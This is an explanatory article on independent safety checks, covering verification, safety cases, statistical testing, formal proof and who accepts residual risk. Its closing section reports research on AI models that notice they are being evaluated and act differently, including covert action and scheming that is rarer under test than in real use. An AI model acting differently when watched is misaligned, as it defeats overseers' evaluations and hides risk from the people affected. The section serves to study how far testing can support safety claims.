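# Independent safety checks: what they can establish, how they fail together, and who accepts the remaining risk

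## What independent checks, safety claims and residual risk are

An independent check is a test, proof, review or monitor whose result does not depend on the people or methods that produced the thing being checked. Engineers have long used such checks on aircraft, nuclear plants, spacecraft and submarines, and AI developers have begun to use them on their most capable models. A check can find faults and give grounds for thinking that few are left. Some risk still remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

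### Four jobs

Suppose a company has just trained a new AI model. Its internal test team measures what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. An outside reviewer, a person or body the company does not employ, checks the team's results for flaws, then tells the company how dangerous the model seems and what to do about it. An executive decides whether to release the model. These people do four jobs: producing evidence, checking it, advising, and accepting the risk.

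The jobs are easy to confuse. In May 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But it agreed because of evidence that had come in since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

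So METR, as the checker, endorsed the conclusion but rejected the evidence for it, which anyone who heard only that METR agreed would have missed. METR also supplied some of the missing evidence through its own evaluations and advised Anthropic on how to run better surveys. The decision to accept the risk was Anthropic's, and it had already made that decision by releasing the model.

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) has separate words for the last two jobs. The designated decision authority, usually one person, "approves" a document by signing it. Several people may "concur", which means putting on record that a proposed course of action is acceptable. For example, a project manager approves a software development plan, and the safety office concurs.

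In safety-critical industries, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer usually makes an argument for safety, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the decision-makers then receive it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the argument and makes the decision. Even then, the regulator must judge separately whether the evidence is sound and whether the remaining danger is worth taking, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the other.

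### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the developers built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether what they built is right for its use. NASA summarizes verification as ensuring "you built it right" and validation as ensuring "you built the right thing", phrases it took from a standard of the engineering association IEEE. The current edition, IEEE (2025), keeps both checks and applies them to hardware and whole systems as well as software.

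A system can pass verification and fail validation. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of guidance software that was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its operating environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Someone who verified the software against its original specification could reasonably have passed it. Validation would have meant checking whether that specification still matched the conditions of Ariane 5's flight.

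Software engineers do not always separate verification from validation. A committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s noted in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* that practitioners treated them as one effort to make sure the software would work. The line is even harder to draw for AI models, because nobody writes down in advance what a model should do with every request that millions of users might make. Testers therefore have only a limited specification to verify against, and most safety tests of a new model are closer to validation.

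### Claims, cases and confidence

Here, a safety claim is a statement that a system will cause a given harm no more often than a stated rate, in stated conditions of use. Nobody can check a claim without these details, such as "the model is safe". A National Research Council committee wanted every claim to name the property the system should have, the assumptions about its surroundings and the level of dependability, preferably as a number, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. The committee also expected that developers would assure different properties of one system to very different degrees. For example, a hospital might have strong grounds to believe that a pump will not overdose a patient but weak grounds to believe that its display will never freeze.

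Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative example of such a claim for an AI model. The harm is an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the rate is a probability below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year. The conditions are that anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and flags it to staff. If a thousand such models ran at once, each exactly at that limit, there would be about one such event every ten thousand years on average. A reviewer could test a claim in this form. Anthropic's conclusion that a risk was "very low" gives no rate, so two reviewers could agree with it while having quite different rates in mind.

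A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the scheme of Buhl and colleagues it has four parts:

- The scope describes the system and the conditions in which the argument holds.
- The objectives are the safety requirements that the system has to meet, such as the 10⁻⁷ limit.
- The arguments are a hierarchy of smaller claims which together imply that the system meets the objectives.
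- The evidence is whatever supports the smaller claims, such as test results, expert consultations, or reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

The sketched safety case is based on inability, the claim that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into a list of dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them. The case includes a margin for improvement because users may find ways to get better work out of the model after release. Once those improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

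A safety case differs from a collection of test reports in two ways. It has to explain why the system is safe enough, so it isn't sufficient to say "we followed the standard" or "we ran the best available tests" without showing why that makes the system safe enough. Reviewers also assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues object that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

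Confidence is the probability that a safety claim is true, given the evidence and the doubts about it. It differs from the failure rate stated in the claim. An engineer might be 99% confident that a device fails less than once in a thousand uses, but 60% confident that it fails less than once in a million. Confidence can also change while the system stays the same, as it did for METR, whose view of Claude Opus 4.6 rested on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report.

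A safety claim should state both the estimated risk and the confidence in that estimate. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is no more than one in ten million, and that if this is wrong, the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a hundred thousand, which is a hundred times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Mathematics can establish how far testing can reduce that doubt.

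### Residual risk and its acceptance

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures and checks. It includes known hazards that people have decided to accept, as well as the chance that the checks missed something or that the safety claim is false.

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed with a stated residual risk, and the acceptance authority is the named person or body entitled to make it. *Risk acceptance*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, treats acceptance as a separate step in which the approving bodies must accept whatever risk is left after mitigation before the system is approved to operate. Some regulators have a clear criterion for this, such as that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable. Elsewhere the justification is more ad hoc.

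Skipping a check also leaves a risk for someone to accept, and without a rule assigning that risk, nobody in particular is responsible for it. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software handbook, quotes a 2012 recommendation on critical software from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The panel wanted a formal waiver process for cases where NASA could not pay for an independent check, with "an accountable individual to accept the associated risk and document it". NASA agreed. A project that meets the criteria for an independent check but gets no central funding for one must now find the money elsewhere or obtain a waiver.

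### Three kinds of independence

A colleague at the next desk and a laboratory in another country can both call themselves independent. Engineering standards split the idea into three, and NASA defines them roughly as follows:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem. The hope is that fresh eyes will catch subtle errors that people close to the work overlook.
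- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, by which methods and when, and they can send findings to the programme's managers without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that a group outside the development organisation controls the money for the check, so that nobody can starve it of funds halfway through.

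An older edition of the IEEE standard (IEEE, 2005) extends technical independence to tools. Under it, checkers should use their own tools or test any they share with the developers, because an error in a shared tool can hide an error in the software.

A check can be independent in one way but not in another. At the time of the Shuttle study, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent, because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But it was not financially independent, because the Shuttle programme funded part of its checking, as the National Academies committee pointed out.

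In what IEEE calls the modified form, a main contractor runs the whole project, does at least some of the development and picks another organisation to do the checking. The checkers are separate people with a separate budget, which gives them technical and financial independence. But they report to the contractor whose work they are judging, which weakens their managerial independence. The Shuttle committee, considering a very similar arrangement, thought that checkers who get their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers also lack full technical independence.

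An "integrated" team, in IEEE's terms, has its own management and budget, but it works with the developers, comments on unfinished work and joins their inspections. Its technical independence is in doubt because people who sit in on design discussions may come to share the designers' assumptions.

Organizations choose the weaker arrangements mostly for speed and for the checkers' knowledge of the system. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the farther its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. Checkers from inside the company also don't have to learn the system first, as outsiders do.

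A checker that is independent in all three ways, with its own staff, management and budget, may still see only what the developer hands over. For example, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted version that Anthropic had shared.

### Three disputes

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about whether independent checking can establish that a system is safe. Some hold that testing, proof and careful argument can support a safety claim to a stated confidence. Others reply that nobody can gather enough evidence before the system goes into use to support claims about the very low rates of harm that matter most.

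They also disagree about what a second or third check adds. If two checks each miss one danger in ten, together they will miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they have the same blind spots. Supporters of combining checks rely on diversity, meaning deliberate differences in method, people, tools or evidence, to get close to one in a hundred. Sceptics expect shared failures, where two or more checks miss the same danger, to be common even among checks that look different, because some dangers are hard for everyone to see.

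The remaining dispute is over who should accept the residual risk and what they should have to put on record. One view is that the developer's leaders should accept it, because they know the system best and are accountable for the result. The opposing view is that a company that profits from a release should not judge a risk that falls mainly on other people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly reflects both views. Anthropic states in its own risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it also writes in the policy that the best arrangement for the industry would probably be for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

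## The case that safety can be demonstrated to a stated confidence

People who think checking can establish safety argue that engineers can make a narrow claim, work out how much evidence it needs, collect that evidence, and state how sure they are. They do not usually promise certainty, but for many systems a stated level of confidence is enough. For example, a nuclear protection system acts only when a reactor enters a potentially dangerous state. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, report that some of these systems must have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in every 10,000 times they are needed. Ordinary testing can support a claim of that size.

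Littlewood and Strigini argue that describing software failure requires probability, because nobody knows which inputs will come up in future or which of them would trigger a fault. Their argument applies even to a program that always does the same thing when it gets the same input in the same state. A failure probability of one in a thousand means that, in actual use, one input in a thousand triggers a fault on average.

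### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a shutdown system fails with probability p each time the plant needs it. It then passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true failure probability is higher than p, a clean run is even less likely. So the engineers choose n large enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C,

where C is the confidence they want. If all n tests pass, they can exclude a failure probability of p or more at confidence C, because a system that bad would have had a chance of at most 1 − C of getting through.

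Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). For p = 0.001 and C = 99%, that is 4,603 tests. For p = 0.0001 it is 46,050, which would take about a month at one test a minute. When p is small, n is close to 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 3/p for 95%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives engineers these figures. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more tests, while demonstrating a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many.

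Strictly, C describes the test, and the probability that the claim is true also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand. If they initially considered every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, the two numbers are almost equal. But an assessor might initially have given the system one chance in ten of being perfect and nine in ten of failing once in a thousand demands. After 4,603 clean tests, that assessor should be about 92% sure that the system is perfect, even though C is 99%.

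After one failed test, the engineers could still exclude p = 0.001 with 99% confidence if they ran about 6,600 tests in total and saw no other failure. In practice they will want to repair the fault, which changes the system, so they must start counting again. Even a system with a tenth of the target failure probability has a 37% chance of at least one failure in 4,603 tests.

Software needs this much sampling because it lacks the continuity of physical things. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes can infer that it will hold nine. But a program can handle 9 and 10 correctly and crash on 9.5, which is why the National Research Council committee thought that limited testing of software rarely gives compelling evidence about all conditions.

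Computers can run some of these tests very fast, though. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test set-up at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. On a modest machine with 32 cores, the 4.6 million tests needed for a one-in-a-million claim would take less than eight minutes. Within a day, such a machine could also try every possible input to a small control program with three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags as inputs. Testers who try every input don't need the formula, because no inputs are left untested. For a larger safety monitor, it may be enough to try every input that ought to trigger a shutdown, if there are only a few million of them. Testers would still have to check separately for shutdowns that happen when they shouldn't.

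Even a rough figure can change what engineers do next. In a simplified example from Ashmore, a system fails if one mechanical part breaks, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻². Engineers who assume that the software practically never fails will work on the first part. But if they can justify only a failure probability of 10⁻² for the software, it and the backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming independence. That is ten times the first part's failure probability, so the engineers should start with the software and its backup.

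### What the tests have to be like

The formula holds only if the tests resemble real use, testers notice every failure, each test is independent of the others, and the system stays the same.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the tests, and they give maintenance modes as an example. Some critical software has a special combination of inputs that lets a technician look at its internal data, and in this mode it stops doing its normal job. The test records do not include that combination, because nobody regards it as normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software will fail each time, despite a perfect record on inputs that were otherwise the same.

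Requiring the test inputs to have a mix identical to that of future inputs is demanding, but the effect of a mismatch can be estimated. If a fraction e of future inputs is of a kind the tests never sampled, and the system might fail on all of them, its failure probability could rise from p to about p + e. A claimed failure probability of one in ten thousand can therefore be supported only if unfamiliar inputs are much rarer than one in ten thousand. A claim of one in a hundred can be supported with far more of them. Ashmore suggests testing with several plausible mixes when nobody is sure of the right one.

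Attackers break this condition on purpose. If an AI developer tested a misuse monitor on 4,603 harmful requests from past traffic and it caught them all, the result would apply to similar requests, but not to one that someone spent a week designing to get past the monitor.

The other conditions can fail in less obvious ways. Ladkin and Littlewood describe another case, in which a developer had tried to keep software from depending on GPS signals and was sure that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Tests can also fail to be independent if a program keeps something in memory from one run to the next. And a test counts as a pass only if a person or program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is easy for a shutdown signal but much harder for, say, a long piece of advice from a chatbot.

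### When past use counts as evidence

A system already in service has, in effect, been tested many times, on real inputs instead of a tester's guess at them. For software that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of demands. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours, they need about 460,000 hours without a failure. That is over fifty years for one machine, but less than three weeks for a thousand identical machines in the same kind of use.

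Records of this sort are the best evidence that very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. A tentative estimate for some aircraft software is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, although the analysts found it extremely difficult to get trustworthy data from the records. Both figures became available only after the software had been in use for a long time.

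A "proven in use" argument goes further by applying the old record to a new installation. Ladkin and Littlewood think that most attempts fail. They describe a customer who wants to run critical software on an operating system with about 100 million logged hours without a failure of the relevant function. Because an operating system's behaviour can depend on anything that has happened since it started up, each run from start-up to shut-down counts as a single trial, however long it lasts. The input to that trial is everything that arrived during the run, including when it arrived. Such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice, so the customer has no realistic way to show that the new use will draw on the same sequences as the old.

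The argument is much stronger for a simple device that acts on demand and resets itself each time. Suppose a plant operator wants to install a protection unit that has worked in fifty plants of the same design. Its record in those plants is good evidence if the unit has the same software version and settings, the new plant will make the same kinds of demands in the same proportions, and the logs include every demand and every failure. If people at the old plants noticed and logged only the failures that caused damage, the unit may have failed many more times than the record shows.

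### Machine-checked proof

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every input, including any an attacker would choose. To construct a proof, people write in formal logic a property the system should have, a model of the system, and their assumptions. They then show, step by step, that the model has the property if the assumptions hold. A program called a proof checker verifies each step.

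A proof checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof, which makes it an unusually pure case of an independent check. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models very well, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

The classic example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows. Therefore, if the proof's assumptions hold, no program running on the kernel, even a malicious one, can make it crash or loop forever. The work took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, including the development of general tools. Early use and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had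 exposed 16 defects in the code, and the proof work exposed another 144.

The first slide of a talk by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), *seL4 Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, advertised "0 bugs", with an asterisk and the words "conditions apply". According to seL4's list of conditions, *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. A separate proof that programs cannot learn secrets without permission does not cover timing leaks, which the developers know are possible. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors under the project's listed assumptions.

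The project's developers see the list as a strength because a reviewer who wants to trust the kernel can focus on a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

Twenty person-years is too much for most software, but AI has cut the cost. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that bombards such libraries with generated inputs to see if they crash. Each existing test asked whether a program survived one input, and the team restated it as a property of all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope:

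- The proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which calls a library in a particular way.
- For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).
- The model is of a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have come close to covering them.

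The work took a few weeks, but it proved a weaker property than the seL4 developers did in 20 person-years. They proved that their code follows a full specification, whereas one of these libraries could return the wrong answer every time and still satisfy the no-crash property. Some of the proofs apply only to code that Claude had first repaired, and Claude could not prove some other targets. The proofs are also about programs compiled for RISC-V, which most servers and desktop computers do not use, and they do not carry over to versions compiled for other chips. In the same month Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common.

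*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes far more proof than seL4's original, which was about 200,000 lines. People don't have to read all 180 million lines, because the checker has gone through them, but they do have to read the properties and the models. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported how Google DeepMind's AI agents had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal without modifying it. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, or 250 lines of proof for every line to review. The National Research Council committee had suggested that reviewing a case for dependability should cost at most a tenth as much as building it, and checked proofs probably meet that standard easily.

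### No faults of this kind

An experiment from April 2026 shows what a proof protects against. AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library. They proved in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger at kirancodes.me describes having Claude attack the program without telling it that the program was verified. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory faults in the verified code. It found one bug in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and another in the Lean software that every Lean program relies on.

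The proof was good evidence that the program had no faults of the kinds it covered, but it gave no failure rate for the program as a whole. If a proof's assumptions are true, faults of the proved kind never cause a failure, however the program is used and however often. If an assumption is false, the proof can't be used to predict whether failures will happen once a day or once a century. The 105 million runs can't be put into the testing formula to estimate the failure rate either, because the attack generated inputs to provoke crashes, not to resemble normal use.

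Confidence in a proof is therefore the probability that the property is the right one, the model matches the real machine, and the checker works. Unlike confidence in a test result, it can't be calculated from a count of passes, so engineers have to judge it from reviews and experience. seL4's developers regard an error in the checker as very unlikely and would worry about the other assumptions first. According to Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, the difficult part is now choosing the specification and the model, because AI has made the proofs themselves easy to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would like people to say which properties of software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". This seems right, and it matters more now that AI can prove trivial properties as easily as important ones.

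### What the defenders concede

Defenders of testing and of proof acknowledge these limits. Ladkin and Littlewood write that statistical evaluation "does not provide certainty about software properties", and that it is not enough on its own where a rule requires a property to hold. If a regulator accepted a hundred claims, each with exactly 99% confidence, it should expect about one to be false. Among defenders of proof, seL4's developers point out that a cosmic ray can change a computer's memory, and that no mathematics gives absolute guarantees about the physical world.

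A claim that both groups could accept would need many conditions. For the shutdown system, it might be that this version of the software, in plants with this pattern of demands, fails less than once in ten thousand demands, with 99% confidence. A proof might also show that the software never crashes on any input, provided that the processor behaves as its model predicts. If the operator installs an update or replaces a sensor, the engineers have to show again that the old evidence still applies. They also concede that stronger claims require proportionally more testing, and that testing alone cannot realistically support a claim as strong as a single failure in a billion hours.

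## The case that very high safety cannot be shown before use

Regulators want some systems to fail so rarely that nobody could run enough tests to confirm it. The best-known requirement is for civil airliners, which should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that such strict requirements are not absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each airliner has many critical systems.

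Sceptics agree that some software may be this reliable, but they argue that its developers cannot know this until people have used it for a very long time.

### A million years of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A computer that exactly meets this target fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers testing one unit would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. The wait would be about 114,000 years with ten units and 114 years with 10,000. Laboratories can rarely afford more than ten, because fault-tolerant systems are very expensive. Even these waits are too short, since one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. By the formula for failure-free tests, 99% confidence takes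 about 4.6 times as long.

The result depends on how often the system acts. A flight control computer that handles ten inputs a second gets 360,000 in ten hours, and it can fail on fewer than three in a million billion and still meet the target. But if a system gets one input a month and testers can try ten a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of only 16 days. They set this case aside because real-time control systems are not that slow. However, some protection systems act only on rare demands, and the argument is weaker for them if each test is quick.

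Computers have also become much faster since 1993. If a laboratory ran simulated flight computers on 100,000 processors, each a hundred times faster than real time, it would complete 10¹⁰ hours in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they think other doubts then matter more, such as whether engineers can trust the simulator and the test oracle, the means of checking whether each answer is right. Suppose the simulator leaves out an event that happens once in ten million hours. If the software failed every time that event occurred, it would fail a thousand times as often as the target allows, and no number of simulated hours would reveal it.

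### Finding and fixing faults

Engineers repair the faults that testing uncovers, so they might hope to predict how reliable software will become from how fast it improves. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of repair. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight computer's target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

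For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolation therefore shortens the 1.14-million-year test by a factor of about 25 at most, but engineers would need it to be many thousands of times shorter. They would also have to assume that a trend seen over six repairs continues for another seventeen.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. Each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the software less. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000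 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can predict how serious it will be, so engineers have to start counting runs without failure again after each repair.

### Evidence other than tests

Suppose that an assessor who knows nothing else about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, the assessor should believe that the chance of another t hours without a failure is

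t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without one, but only one chance in a thousand of doing so for the next million. An assessor who wants to claim more must have had strong grounds for trusting the program before the test began.

The developer's record is one possible source of such grounds. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a chance of failure of more than 8%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because few developers have the data to show that their earlier products met such a strict target.

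Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm by testing that backup programs fail independently. Suppose that three separately written programs vote on every output, so the system fails only when at least two of them fail together, and that each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the system fails about three times in ten billion hours. But if two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would most likely reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Experiments on separately written programs have found many more joint failures than independence predicts.

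Proof has advanced the most since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini thought it might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. There are now several, including the seL4 kernel. Their main objection, that a proof applies to a formal description and not to the product in the real world, still holds. In their retrospective they complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such data would help an assessor decide how much to trust the next proof.

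Manufacturers can also change a trusted design a little at a time and let each version build up a record of use. That works only if the effects of each change are simple and well understood. In some large programs, a fix eventually becomes as likely to make the program worse as to improve it.

Combining these kinds of evidence usually helps only a little, because a feasible test can expose a bad system but can hardly distinguish a good one from an extraordinarily good one. Suppose a developer's record gives an assessor 11/12 confidence that a new program meets a target of one failure in a billion hours, and that if the program misses the target, it fails once in 100,000 hours. The program then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. The worse program would have passed that test 99% of the time, so the assessor's doubt falls only from 8.33% to 8.26%.

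### Deciding without a demonstration

The aviation software standard of the time, DO-178, gave guidance on good practice but set no numerical requirement for software errors, because its drafters found no method that could give enough confidence in such a figure. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased this as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". The general safety standard IEC 61508 has a similar difficulty, since one part highly recommends statistical testing at the top safety level and another states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes.

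In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini describe three choices when very high safety cannot be shown before use. People can use the system with limited confidence that it meets its requirement, decide not to use it, or set a less strict requirement, at least for the system's early life. This last choice would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which Littlewood and Strigini prefer to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

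Some people had used the 1993 argument to defend the standard, arguing that it is pointless to ask for an impossible demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reject this. Anyone who prefers one set of engineering practices to another must think the preferred set makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability. It seems better to state that claim, along with the doubts about it, than to leave it implicit.

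They also made clear that they had set no universal limit on what anyone can show. Even sympathetic authors had cited them for one, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on demand. They wrote that applying the same limit to all systems "would be absurd". A nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code and no operating system, so its engineers can show far more than the engineers of an air traffic control network can. Large AI models are clearly among the most difficult cases.

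### How doubt limits a claim

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out how much a small doubt can cost. Suppose that an assessor has a doubt of x about the claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most y. In the worst case that fits this belief, the system fails with probability exactly y if the claim is true, and fails every time if it is false. The chance that it fails on a random demand is then

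(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.001, this is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011. So an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands can safely assume only that it fails at most about once in 91 demands.

Making the claim stronger barely helps. Even if the assessor were 99% sure that the system never fails, the worst case would still be one failure in 100. To rely on no more than one failure in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that there is no more than one in 10,000. To rely on no more than one in a billion, the assessor's remaining doubt would have to be smaller than one in a billion, and it is hard to see how an expert could justify that.

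The worst case assumes that a system that misses its target fails every time, which hardly anyone believes. A few tests can rule that out. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst-case failure probability is about 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it drops to 0.00057, because a system that often failed would probably have failed by then. It can fall below 0.0005 only if the assessor also thought from the start that the system might have no faults, which a proof could help to justify.

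This improvement assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the oracle makes no mistakes. An assessor who doubts either assumption can't remove the doubt by running more of the same tests. A 1% chance that the tests are invalid is still 1% after a million clean runs, so the worst case stays near 0.01. AI models give assessors new reasons for this kind of doubt.

### Models that notice the test

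An AI model, unlike a flight computer, may be able to tell when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers examined Claude's internal workings and found signs that it identified the situation as a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with users.

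Models can also tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. In a random pair of one test record and one real record, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time; guessing would give 50%. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

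If a model behaves the same way whether or not it notices a test, the results still apply to real use. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed:

- In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe, a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation. It did so less often when they introduced the thought that this was a test.
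- *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not seem to change outcomes systematically. In one episode a model reasoned that the correct behaviour in the test might be to refuse, and then did what the operator had asked.
- Anthropic's own audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

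Running more tests does not reveal how much a model's behavior differs between tests and real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal this, even if some of the tests look just like real use. One model might misbehave half the time everywhere, while another always misbehaves in obvious tests and never in realistic ones. If testers use equal numbers of obvious and realistic tests, both models score 50%. In an invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If noticing the tests lowers its rate by 20 percentage points, it schemes 25% of the time in real use.

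For ordinary software, a mismatch between tests and use matters only in proportion to the share of real inputs that the tests did not cover. That share may be tiny for a flight computer, but it could be close to 100% for a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them, because the tests would have sampled almost nothing that matters in real use.

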